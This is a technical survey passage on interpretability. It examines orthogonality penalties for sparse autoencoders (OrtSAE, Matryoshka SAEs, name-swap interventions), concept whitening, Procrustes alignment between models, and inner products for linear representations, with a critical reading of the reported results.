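The Welch bound implies that a penalty on a large dictionary is useful mainly for separating the closest pairs of atoms. The OrtSAE penalty does this directly by using the largest cosine. It doesn't affect atoms that point in opposite directions, because their cosine is negative. This seems sensible, since Elhage and colleagues found that networks often store two features in opposite directions.

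To limit computation, Korznikov and colleagues split 65,536 atoms into eight chunks of 8,192 and compare atoms only within each chunk, which reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of eight. With the chunk size fixed, doubling the dictionary doubles the computation, whereas comparing every pair would quadruple it. The drawback is that two similar atoms share a chunk on only about one step in eight. The average cosine between an atom and its closest neighbour was about 0.20 with 64 chunks, compared with 0.10 with four.

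*OrtSAE* trains most of its SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens of web text and an average of 25 to 130 active atoms. It repeats the main tests on layer 20 of Gemma and layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, with 70 active atoms. The method keeps the BatchTopK rule for choosing active atoms, so comparing it with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE isolates the effect of the penalty. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026.

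### What the penalty changed

The table shows results for layer 20 of Gemma. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality, so higher is better, while lower is better in the other columns. The Matryoshka SAE is an alternative remedy, explained in the next subsection.

| SAE | Explained variance | Cosine with closest atom | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 |
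| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |

The penalty cut absorption by 57% and lowered explained variance by less than one percentage point. On Llama, absorption fell 53%, from 0.148 to 0.070, and explained variance fell from 0.769 to 0.762. The 65% reduction in the paper's abstract is for layer 12 of Gemma.

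The composition score is the share of variance in an SAE's atoms that a second SAE, trained on those atoms, explains. The second SAE has a quarter as many atoms and rebuilds each original atom from about four of its own. A low score means the original atoms are hard to build from shared parts. However, nearly perpendicular vectors are hard to build from shared parts whatever they represent, and a dictionary of random directions would also score well. The improvement therefore partly follows from the lower cosines. The same is true of another test in the paper, which measures how much atoms with high cosines cluster.

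Absorption is better evidence because the test involves known features. Researchers train a linear classifier, or probe, to predict a token's first letter from the activations, and find the atoms that best represent each letter. They then look for tokens on which the probe is right but these main atoms contribute too little. Chanin and colleagues also required confirmation that another atom had taken over, which they sought by switching atoms off and observing the model's spelling. This works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by later layers the model has already copied the letter to another position in the text. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, *SAEBench* instead measures each atom's contribution along the probe's direction. This allows testing at layer 20 but does not confirm that the model uses the absorbed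 information.

The newer test may also overstate how much OrtSAE reduces absorption. According to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the test counts at most three absorbing atoms per token, and only those with a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe. The "short" atom, at 0.12, would only just have qualified. A penalty that slightly lowered the cosine of such atoms could put them below the threshold, and the test would then not count them even if the letter atom still failed to fire.

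On other tests, the penalty made little difference. A language model could explain OrtSAE's atoms about as well as those of the other SAEs. Scores were also similar on sparse probing and on RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of a city, such as its country, can be changed without affecting others. OrtSAE did better at removing spurious correlations, but at layer 20 of Gemma the score rose only from 0.308 to 0.322. That gain is less than the smallest difference Chanin's audit found reliable, and Chanin advises against using this test at all.

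Korznikov and colleagues also rebuilt BatchTopK atoms from OrtSAE atoms. One BatchTopK atom that fired only on "Queen" was close to a sum of two OrtSAE atoms, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles. Another, for "jaw", split into "jaw", mouths and the word fragment "aw". We would expect these examples if the penalty had undone some absorption. But the researchers selected atoms whose reconstruction had a cosine similarity above 0.95, and they do not report how many met this condition.

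### What "9% more distinct features" means

Korznikov and colleagues report in their abstract that OrtSAE finds 9% more distinct features. This figure is the share of OrtSAE's 65,536 atoms that had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with every atom in a BatchTopK dictionary of the same size. By the same measure, 1.5% of the BatchTopK atoms were unique.

Such atoms could represent features that the BatchTopK SAE missed, or they could be a by-product of the penalty. The reconstruction error has little influence on an atom that is rarely active, while the penalty affects every atom equally, so the penalty may push rarely active atoms into empty parts of the space. Paulo and Belrose found that ordinary SAEs with different random seeds also have many unmatched atoms. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know what the 9% respond to and how many unmatched atoms a second BatchTopK SAE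 with another seed would have.

### Matryoshka SAEs and token masking

Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs in 2025. Their training requires a small first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The smallest part is too small to include an "elephant" atom, so its "starts with E" atom must fire on "elephant" to keep the error low. Later atoms can then add only what is missing. This removes the advantage of absorption without constraining the angles between atoms.

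The Matryoshka SAE also had less absorption than OrtSAE, with 0.015 against 0.095 at layer 20 of Gemma and 0.022 against 0.070 on Llama. Yet OrtSAE's atoms were more orthogonal in both models, with a lower average cosine between each atom and its closest neighbour. The "short" example makes this less surprising, because a cosine of 0.12 was enough for absorption there, and OrtSAE's average is still 0.112. Random directions would average about 0.09, so a stronger penalty could not lower it much further.

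Matryoshka SAEs also scored higher on removing spurious correlations and on targeted probe perturbation, though Chanin's audit gives reason to discount both results. Their main disadvantage is less accurate reconstruction, with explained variance 0.025 lower than OrtSAE's on Gemma and 0.040 lower on Llama. But much of this difference may not affect the language model's predictions. When Korznikov and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 12 with reconstructions from 70 active atoms, the model's prediction loss was 2.5321 with the Matryoshka SAE and 2.5319 with OrtSAE. With 40 active atoms, the gap was larger, with losses of 2.5786 and 2.5646 respectively.

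Another drawback is feature hedging, in which a dictionary that is too small mixes correlated features. Suppose the smallest part has an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador", and a fifth of the dogs in the text are labradors. The error is then smallest if the "dog" atom points slightly towards "labrador". A test for absorption would not detect this mixing, because the atom still fires on every dog.

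Korznikov and colleagues also mention a 50% increase in training time for Matryoshka SAEs, but they measured 15%. With eight chunks, OrtSAE took 11% longer to train than BatchTopK, and with 64 it took 4% longer. Both figures are for a version that computes the penalty only on every fifth step. Speed is therefore not a strong reason to prefer OrtSAE.

Matryoshka SAEs don't eliminate absorption either. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, trained them with 4,096 atoms, 20 of them active at a time. Absorption was about 9% on Gemma 2 2B and 14% on the smaller Pythia 160M. They then replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "…" before running the language model, to break up patterns in which features occur together. This lowered absorption to about 5% and 12%. With 80 active atoms on Gemma, however,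 masking raised it from 1.0% to 2.7%. Masking can weaken associations between words but not an implication within a single word, since every remaining "elephant" still starts with E.

### Fitting a language model to a nearly orthogonal dictionary

OrtSAE changes only how we describe a language model. In *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) also adapt the model to the dictionary, aiming to change one concept inside the model without disturbing others. They apply the principle of independent mechanisms, also used in the work on orthogonal Jacobians, to an SAE's atoms.

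Their penalty is a constant times the sum of (dᵢ·dⱼ)² over all pairs of atoms dᵢ and dⱼ. Computing it for 65,536 atoms would be too slow, so each training step uses 1,024 atoms chosen at random. Each pair is therefore sampled on only about one step in 4,000. The penalty also applies to pairs with any cosine, while OrtSAE's concentrates on the closest neighbours.

Training has two stages:

1. They start from a public TopK SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, reduce it to 20 active atoms, and train it further on MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematical problems with worked solutions. They do this once without a penalty and once for each of three strengths, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.
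2. They insert each SAE into the language model, so that everything passing from layer 12 to later layers goes through it. They freeze the atoms and fine-tune the rest of the model, including the SAE's encoder, on the same problems.

The four models did not differ significantly in accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, so the penalty did not visibly harm performance on this task. A language model matched descriptions of their features to text about equally well for all four, with 37–47% correct compared with 20% for guessing.

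The fine-tuning is also a limitation. An unadapted language model may not work well with only 20 active atoms, and results for the adapted model may not hold for the original. In a preliminary experiment with Wikipedia text, the adapted model had a reasonable prediction loss but often generated false statements. A model fine-tuned without an SAE did not have this problem. Miller and colleagues suspect that general text contains more concepts than the SAE has atoms.

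### A bound on spill-over

Suppose the atoms have unit length and we strengthen feature j by adding δdⱼ to the activations. The dot product with dⱼ rises by δ, but the dot product with any other atom dᵢ changes by δ times the cosine between dᵢ and dⱼ. If δ is 200 and the cosine is 0.1, feature i appears to rise by 20.

Miller and colleagues turn this into a bound on the error in the model's output. Let z be the true strengths of the n features. In their idealised model, the output probabilities should depend on the scores Az, where A is a fixed matrix. But later layers receive only the sum Dz and read each feature by taking a dot product with its atom. They therefore see DᵀDz instead of z, and after the change to feature j the error in the readings is

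(DᵀD − I)(z + δeⱼ),

where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by A can stretch this error by at most ‖A‖, the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, can at most halve the error or leave it smaller still.

To average over inputs, they assume that each input has K active features, chosen uniformly at random. The strengths of these features are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². If q is the average squared cosine between different atoms, the squared error in the output probabilities, averaged over inputs and features, is at most

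½‖A‖²(n − 1)q(Kσ² + δ²).

The bound falls as the atoms get closer to perpendicular, which supports the motive for the penalty. But random directions already come close to the lowest possible q, so a penalty can at most undo the clustering that SAE training creates. The bound may also be too loose to matter, because the squared difference between two sets of probabilities never exceeds 2.

Some of the assumptions do not fit the SAE. The strengths of its active features are always positive, so they cannot have mean zero. Assuming that active features are chosen uniformly at random rules out hierarchies such as "dog" and "labrador", where features occur together. The later layers of a fine-tuned language model can learn to correct for interference, so they need not read features by simple dot products.

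Miller and colleagues checked the bound on small artificial dictionaries with 12 atoms in eight dimensions. Output errors grew with q but stayed well below the bound. Even the dictionary with the lowest average, 0.071, has two pairs of atoms with a cosine of 0.95, according to the formula they used to build it, so changing a feature in one of those pairs would still disturb its partner.

Miller and colleagues also say that the penalty makes the features identifiable, citing the theorem that sparse codes are unique when coherence is low enough. With 20 active atoms, the theorem requires the cosine between every pair of atoms to be below 0.026. Even a random dictionary of this size has a pair with a cosine of about 0.13, so a penalty on the sum of squared cosines is unlikely to meet the condition. All four SAEs started from the same trained SAE, and the name features kept the same positions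 in each, so the experiments don't test whether separate runs with the penalty would find the same atoms.

### Swapping names in arithmetic problems

Miller and colleagues tested interventions using 12 features they found for men's first names, including Jerry, Mike and Andrew, and 30 arithmetic problems about men. They put each name into each problem, then tried to replace it inside the model with each of the other 11, for a total of 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 swaps. Wherever the original name appeared, they set its feature to zero and the new name's feature to 200. A successful swap should change the name in the model's answer but not the arithmetic.

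The correct new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strictest penalty. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported 60.1% and 70.9%. All the models removed the old name almost every time. Arithmetic accuracy stayed between 60% and 66% across all penalties and feature strengths, so the penalty did not improve the model's reasoning after the swap.

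In a more unusual swap, they replaced a name with a feature for the prefix "aqua", which normally fired on words such as "aquarium". The model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem. This shows that later layers fit an inserted feature to its context, although it is only one example.

Two further measures show how much else changed. Text overlap is the share of a reference answer's word sequence that also appears, in order, in the answer after the swap. Feature divergence measures how much the distribution of SAE activity changes. Less interference means a higher overlap and a lower divergence. On the name problems, the two weaker penalties did no better than no penalty. Miller and colleagues also tested five animals and five places, with these results:

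| Penalty | Animals: overlap | Animals: divergence | Places: overlap | Places: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.761 | 0.259 | 0.898 | 0.236 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.894 | 0.246 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.797 | 0.229 | 0.871 | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.894 | 0.182 |

For animals, every penalty improved the overlap, but the strictest one did not give the lowest divergence. For places, only the strictest penalty lowered the divergence, and none improved the overlap. We would expect a more consistent pattern if smaller cosines steadily reduced interference.

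A smaller experiment on Llama 3.2 1B supports the name result. New names appeared more often as the penalty became stricter, and the two strictest settings removed the old name more reliably. Arithmetic accuracy was somewhat lower with the stricter penalties, but the difference was not significant.

The improvement in name swaps is probably real, since it appears in two models. Its size is less certain, because there was only one SAE for each penalty strength and the 3,960 swaps reuse the same 12 names and 30 problems, so they provide less evidence than 3,960 independent swaps would. First names may also be a favourable case, because they are interchangeable and the arithmetic does not depend on them. On RAVEL, which involves changing related facts about a city, OrtSAE had no advantage over an ordinary SAE.

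### Should related features be perpendicular?

The main objection to these penalties is that related features may really have similar directions, which a penalty would distort. This objection is weaker than it appears for hierarchies, because features can occur together and still have perpendicular directions, as in the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues. In that example, the atom for feature 1 is distorted because it absorbed the direction of feature 0, and a penalty would push it back towards its own true direction.

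*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theory that a model represents "corgi" as the "dog" direction plus a difference that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The full "corgi" direction then overlaps with "dog", but the difference need not. An orthogonality penalty would favour one atom for "dog" and another for the difference, with both active for a corgi. This loses nothing, provided that the second atom is interpreted as "corgi, given that this is a dog".

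The objection is stronger for features at the same level. In the theory, the differences between breeds lie in a low-dimensional space. Muchane and colleagues' SAE gives each general atom its own small SAE for the specific cases, and one version places 16 specific atoms in a four-dimensional space. By the Welch bound, at least two of them must have a cosine of 0.45 or more in absolute value. If breeds really have this structure, a penalty must either push their atoms out of the space where the breeds differ or leave some breeds without an atom. Lim and colleagues found that atoms with close neighbours recur most reliably across training runs, which also suggests that some crowded regions are real.

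Muchane and colleagues used an orthogonality penalty on the dot product between one feature's encoder direction and another feature's atom, so that the presence of one feature does not activate the encoder for another. When they tested without the penalty, they found that it was unnecessary for interpretable features or a sensible hierarchy, but they kept it because it reduced the number of unused atoms.

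This is only modest evidence against the need for a penalty. The researchers judged the features by eye and showed selected examples. They also ran the comparison on the vectors that Gemma uses to score output tokens, not on its internal activations. The upper level of that SAE had only 2,048 atoms in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so all of them could have been perpendicular. The test therefore doesn't cover the dictionaries OrtSAE was designed for, which have more atoms than dimensions.

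The effect on unused atoms also seems to depend on the method. With the strictest penalty, Miller and colleagues' SAE used about two thirds as many atoms as the one without a penalty. They suggest that perpendicular atoms cover the space more efficiently, so the SAE needs fewer. The penalty may also have outweighed the benefit of keeping some useful atoms, and the number of unused atoms alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

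Another approach imposes orthogonality only where the hierarchy requires it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an SAE that picks an atom that fits the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and fits the next atom to the remainder. The remainder is orthogonal to the atom just chosen, so a later atom mostly adds new information. The dictionary can still contain similar atoms, such as those for different breeds, as long as the SAE does not need them for the same input.

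The angles between directions also depend on the inner product used to measure them. Muchane and colleagues found no meaningful features in Gemma's output vectors until they whitened them, which changes these angles. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that SAE atoms are nearly perpendicular under an inner product that puts (DDᵀ)⁻¹ between the two vectors. This has much the same effect as whitening the atoms, and it makes a low average overlap almost automatic. If all the atoms have equal length after the change, their average squared cosine equals the Welch bound, whatever they represent. OrtSAE and Miller and colleagues use ordinary cosines, so their penalties may separate atoms that are already perpendicular in whitened space and miss others that overlap there.

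## Rotations that align embeddings with labelled concepts or with another model

With an orthogonality penalty, the rest of training determines what each atom represents. Researchers can instead choose directions using outside information, such as words labelled positive or negative, example images of a concept, or the activations of a second network. This information can determine the rotation that whitening leaves unspecified, but only for the properties it covers.

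### Ultradense word embeddings

Word embeddings usually spread a property such as sentiment over many coordinates. Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, used a rotation to collect it in a few. Their method, Densifier, starts from a list of words with two labels, such as positive and negative. If a and b are the embeddings of two words, Q is an orthogonal matrix and P keeps only the chosen coordinates, the distance between the words in those coordinates is

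‖PQ(a − b)‖.

Training increases this distance for words with different labels and decreases it for words with the same label. After each gradient step, the method replaces Q with the nearest orthogonal matrix, UVᵀ. U and V come from the singular value decomposition (SVD) Q = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal, with non-negative entries called singular values.

The constraint stops the method from increasing distances by stretching the chosen coordinates. It also preserves everything else in the embedding. But the objective doesn't remove sentiment from the other coordinates, so they may still contain some.

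Rothe and colleagues used a single coordinate for sentiment to predict how positive or negative the words and phrases in a public competition were. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.654 with the reference scores, compared with 0.626 for the winning entry. The most positive words on Twitter included "#blessed" and "#happy", although the training list contained no hashtags. But a rotation can only concentrate information that the embeddings already contain. The correlation for word frequency in English news was only 0.361, compared with 0.622 for sentiment.

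They also trained a classifier to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Its accuracy was 66.6% with the original 400 coordinates, 66.2% with 40 and 64.6% with four, and neither drop was statistically significant. Training was 21 times as fast with 40 coordinates and 44 times as fast with four. However, the classifier also received sentiment scores from existing word lists, so it did not depend on the embeddings alone.

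### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, put a similar rotation inside a neural network. Their module replaces a batch normalisation layer, which centres each coordinate and gives it unit variance but leaves the coordinates correlated. Concept whitening also removes the correlations, then rotates the result:

z̃ = QᵀW(z − μ).

Here z is an activation vector, μ is the mean, W is the ZCA whitening matrix and Q is orthogonal. Column qⱼ of Q is the axis for concept j. For each of k concepts, the researchers supply example images. If mⱼ is the average whitened vector for the examples of concept j, Q should maximise

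q₁·m₁ + … + qₖ·mₖ, subject to QᵀQ = I.

Each concept's examples should therefore have large values on their own axis. The remaining axes have no labels.

Training alternates between two objectives:

1. For 20 batches, the method keeps Q fixed and trains the rest of the network to classify images, updating its estimates of μ and W along the way.
2. It then keeps the rest fixed and updates Q with the concept images. It applies a Cayley transform to the antisymmetric matrix GQᵀ − QGᵀ, where G is the gradient, and multiplies Q by the result, which keeps Q orthogonal. A search at each update chooses the step size.

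The concept images are used only to rotate the axes, not to train the earlier layers to recognise the concepts, so how well an axis can represent its concept depends on the features learned from the classification task. When Chen and colleagues put the module in the second layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, and a picture of a blue bed ranked higher on it than on the "bed" axis. In deeper layers, the same picture ranked high on the "bed" axis. Chen and colleagues see the early axes as a way to discover which simple cues a network uses, but the label "airplane" is misleading in an early layer.

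They tested accuracy on Places365, a large collection of photographs of places. The concepts in each run were three everyday objects, chosen at random from the 80 in another dataset, MS COCO. They replaced one normalisation layer of a trained network with the module and trained for one more pass through the data. The table gives the percentage of places identified correctly, averaged over five runs and several positions of the module.

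| Network | Unmodified | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

The module therefore had almost no effect on accuracy. This result is useful because the later layers had learned to use the old axes and had only one pass to adapt.

### Measuring the purity of a concept axis

Chen and colleagues measured purity by the AUC, which is the probability that a random image of a concept has a higher value on the concept's axis than a random image of something else. Guessing gives 0.5. They tested 14 concepts, training seven at a time. The axes generally scored higher than both the best single channel of an ordinary network and the directions that linear classifiers had found in such a network.

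They also measured how similar the activation vectors were for images of different concepts. In a ResNet18 with seven concepts, the average cosine was 0.05 with concept whitening and about 0.74 without it. Dividing by the similarity within each concept gave ratios of 0.35 and 0.94. Training an ordinary network with an extra loss for recognising the concepts only reduced the 0.94 to 0.85. Rotating vectors does not change the cosines between them, so the improvement must come mainly from centring and whitening, and a random Q would have done about as well. Only the AUC tests whether each axis lines up with its labelled concept.

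To test whether the classifier used a concept, they shuffled the values on that concept's axis between images and measured how much the error grew. Shuffling the "airplane" axis made airfields harder to recognise but had little effect on bedrooms. This is good evidence that the classifier uses the axis, but the axis could also contain information about something other than airplanes.

### Correlated concepts and concepts without labels

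Airplanes often appear with sky, so the average vectors for the two concepts may point in similar directions. Suppose these vectors have equal length and are 60° apart. The best perpendicular axes then lie 15° outside them, one on each side. Each average has a cosine of 0.97 with its own axis and 0.26 with the other. If the averages are only 20° apart, the cosines become 0.82 and 0.57, and the "sky" axis responds strongly to airplanes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full decorrelation may be too strict for such concepts, and suggest giving each general topic several correlated axes and requiring only axes from different topics to be perpendicular.

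*Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem on 9,173 agricultural images in 21 classes. In a plot of images by their similarity to two apple varieties, Melrose and Fuji, ordinary concept whitening put nearly all of them in the same corner. The paper's version arranges the concepts in a tree and is trained so that examples of a general concept activate the axes of its subtypes. A further loss separates related classes while keeping them closer to each other than to less related ones. Rotation preserves distances, so this loss has to change the features themselves.

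In their plots, the new version separated the apples better. Accuracy was about 69% with either method and varied by three or four points between runs. They did not report results for an unmodified network, so the experiment does not test their claim that the method does not harm performance.

Aligned axes can also carry information about concepts outside the labelled set. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes an experiment that used concept whitening to align axes with two concepts and left a third out of training. The paper reports that, although the AUC scores were high, a separate classifier could then predict any of the three concepts from any single latent dimension, aligned or not, with over 95% accuracy.

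Both results are possible because each "dimension" in these networks is a map of activations across the image. The AUC reduces the map to one number, but later layers receive all of it. Whitening also removes only correlations between channels at the same position, so the channels can still depend on one another in other ways, like the uncorrelated but dependent coordinates in the section on ICA. An axis can therefore respond most strongly to its own concept and still carry information about others, including unlabelled ones.

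A fair measure must also allow for concepts that predict each other in the real world. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) proposes the oracle impurity score, which compares how well a learned representation of one concept predicts the other concepts with how well that concept's true label predicts them. If the true label for airplanes predicts sky, the score does not penalize a representation of airplanes that predicts sky equally well. A companion score detects impurities spread over several representations.

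### The orthogonal Procrustes problem

Labels are not necessary if we have two sets of vectors and know which vectors correspond. Let A and B be matrices with n rows each, where row i of A corresponds to row i of B. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

‖AR − B‖².

Expanding the square gives ‖AR‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Rotation preserves lengths, so the first two terms are constant, and we only need to maximise the trace. Let M = AᵀB, with singular value decomposition USVᵀ. The trace equals tr(SVᵀRᵀU). The matrix VᵀRᵀU is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace cannot exceed the sum of the singular values. It reaches this maximum when VᵀRᵀU = I, which gives

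R = UVᵀ.

For example, suppose the vector (2, 0) corresponds to (0, 3), and (0, 1) corresponds to (−1, 0). Then M has rows (0, 6) and (−1, 0), and its singular values are 6 and 1. Replacing both with 1 gives the matrix R with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn. R sends (0, 1) to (−1, 0), as required, but sends (2, 0) to (0, 2) instead of (0, 3), because rotations preserve length.

The same formula gives the best concept axes. Chen and colleagues describe their optimisation as generally intractable, but the objective as written above can be solved exactly. If the columns of M are the averages m₁, …, mₖ, the best axes are the columns of UVᵀ. The formula is not exact for their image networks, because the score for each channel involves a nonlinear pooling step.

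To align two languages, researchers can put the embeddings of English words in A and those of their French translations in B, and fit R to these pairs. To translate a new English word, they rotate its vector and look for the nearest French one. The rotation preserves the distances between English words, so this method works only if the two sets of embeddings have much the same shape. This is why the fitted rotation did much worse in Yamagiwa and colleagues' experiments once they rescaled the embeddings.

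### Rotations between independently trained transformers

Two networks that start from different random weights need not use the same coordinates, even if they learn the same features. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested whether a single rotation explains the difference. The main experiment used nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million parameters and a 512-dimensional residual stream, each trained from a different random seed. McCann trained SAEs on the first version and applied them to the others, with and without a Procrustes alignment fitted to one batch of activations.

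The table gives the range of average results across seven positions in the network. An explained variance below zero means the predictions are worse than always predicting the mean activation. The correlations compare a feature's activity in the two models on the same text.

| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activity | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
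| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0–8% | 15–51% |

The fitted rotation makes the SAE usable on another model. McCann also compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one training run. Rotation raised the explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73, so the coordinates drift even within a single run.

However, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the individual features match. McCann also studied a transformer with 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets. Its SAE explained 94–98% of the variance of random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariances as the activations, compared with 98–99% for rotated activations from another model. A rotation that matched only the covariances might therefore restore most of the reconstruction. The correlations of feature activity, which are a stricter test, recovered only partly. McCann attributes the remaining gap to differences that no rotation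 can remove.

McCann goes further and concludes that the rotation is uniformly random. One piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix, which averaged 31.99, compared with a prediction of 32.00. But the squared distance is

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

so the result means only that the trace of R is close to zero. Simply reordering the coordinates so that none stays in place gives exactly 32. The eigenvalues of R also matched those of random rotations, but a reordering that moves all the coordinates around one large cycle has evenly spread eigenvalues too. A better argument is that R was still 29.6 from the nearest reordering, about as far as a random rotation would be. These results are consistent with a random rotation but do not prove that the rotation is uniformly distributed. Nor is it informative that R was exactly orthogonal, since the Procrustes formula always returns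 an orthogonal matrix.

McCann's comparison of SAEs trained separately on different versions of Pythia is also hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Without any alignment, at least 99% of the atoms at intermediate layers had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91–0.93. If the models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, their feature directions should differ by it too, but the closest of a few thousand random directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates, but the decoder has to reconstruct activations in those same rotated coordinates. The SAEs may have started from the same random atoms and changed little during training, in which case the matches would be unrelated to the models' features.

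The fit also aligns activations rather than weights. In the small transformer, even the best combination of rotations and reorderings left large differences between the weights of two models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns whole networks more flexibly. It uses one orthogonal matrix for the residual stream but reorders the neurons inside each feed-forward layer, because a general rotation does not commute with the nonlinear function there.

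McCann also expects steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, to transfer between models once rotated. The reported experiments did not rotate the vectors, so they show only that unrotated vectors transfer badly. The largest model in the study is tiny by current standards, and McCann leaves tests on models with more than 10 billion parameters to future work.

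### Which inner product does "orthogonal" refer to?

Procrustes alignment uses the ordinary dot product to measure lengths and angles. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, question this choice for the last step of a language model. That step takes the dot product of a context vector λ and a vector γ for each possible next word, and the word's probability is proportional to exp(λ·γ). If we replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ, where A is any invertible matrix, these dot products stay the same, and so do the model's predictions and training loss. The angles between word vectors can change, however, so the loss gives no reason to prefer one set of angles.

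Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They represent a concept by the difference between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without changing the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

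To find one, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, should reveal little about its gender. Suppose there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, with directions in the columns of G. Each word vector is then a sum of these directions with uncorrelated coefficients, so the covariance matrix of the word vectors is Σ = GCGᵀ, where C is diagonal. It follows that GᵀΣ⁻¹G = C⁻¹, which is also diagonal. The concepts are therefore perpendicular under the inner product

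⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀΣ⁻¹b,

which is the ordinary dot product after whitening. It is not the only solution, since the assumption leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues choose the simplest case.

Whitening can greatly change the angle between two directions, as in the linear example from the first section, where the covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.8 before whitening and 0 after it. The original axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular before whitening and have a cosine of −0.8 after it.

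Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For all but one, the paired words differed in a consistent direction. Under the causal inner product, most concepts were nearly perpendicular, apart from groups such as verb forms and languages. The ordinary dot product also worked fairly well in this model, though word frequency overlapped heavily with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma 2B, the ordinary dot product did not capture the relationships between concepts, but the causal inner product did. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same inner product to put words and contexts in one space.

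### Is perpendicularity after whitening informative?

Near-zero inner products are easy to obtain after whitening. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented classification of the words would produce the same geometry. Real models have more words than dimensions, but random directions are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* tests this with the whitened vectors of Gemma 2B. Words for joy looked perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although we might expect them to point in the opposite direction. Categories made up of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", gave similar results, and so did random, untrained word vectors.

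This criticism is a convincing explanation of the zeros but not of the groups of related concepts, which may be partly due to shared words. The differences "adds" minus "add" and "adding" minus "add" both subtract the vector for "add", so they would have a cosine of 0.5 even if the three words had perpendicular vectors of equal length. A fair test would compare related concepts that use different words.

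The experiments on changing the output are also not fully independent evidence. To change a concept with direction g, Park and colleagues add a multiple of Σ⁻¹g to the context vector. After "Long live the", a large enough change along the gender direction made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king", but had little effect on the odds of "King" against "king". The change in those log-odds is proportional to the causal inner product between g and the difference of the two word vectors, so this result measures the same near-zero overlap again.

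A test on text that was not used to find the directions gives better evidence that they are meaningful. The direction from French to Spanish words separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. This test uses the dot product of a context vector and a word direction, which is the same for every choice of A, so the result doesn't support any particular inner product between the directions.

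Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that anyone making a claim about representations should state which changes of coordinates leave it true. Any invertible linear map preserves whether vectors lie on a common line or plane, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve all angles. This matters inside an attention head, which takes dot products between query vectors and key vectors. We can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose without changing the model's output, so the angle between two queries depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. Rotary position encoding, a common way to represent word order, restricts which matrices we can use but does not make such angles meaningful.

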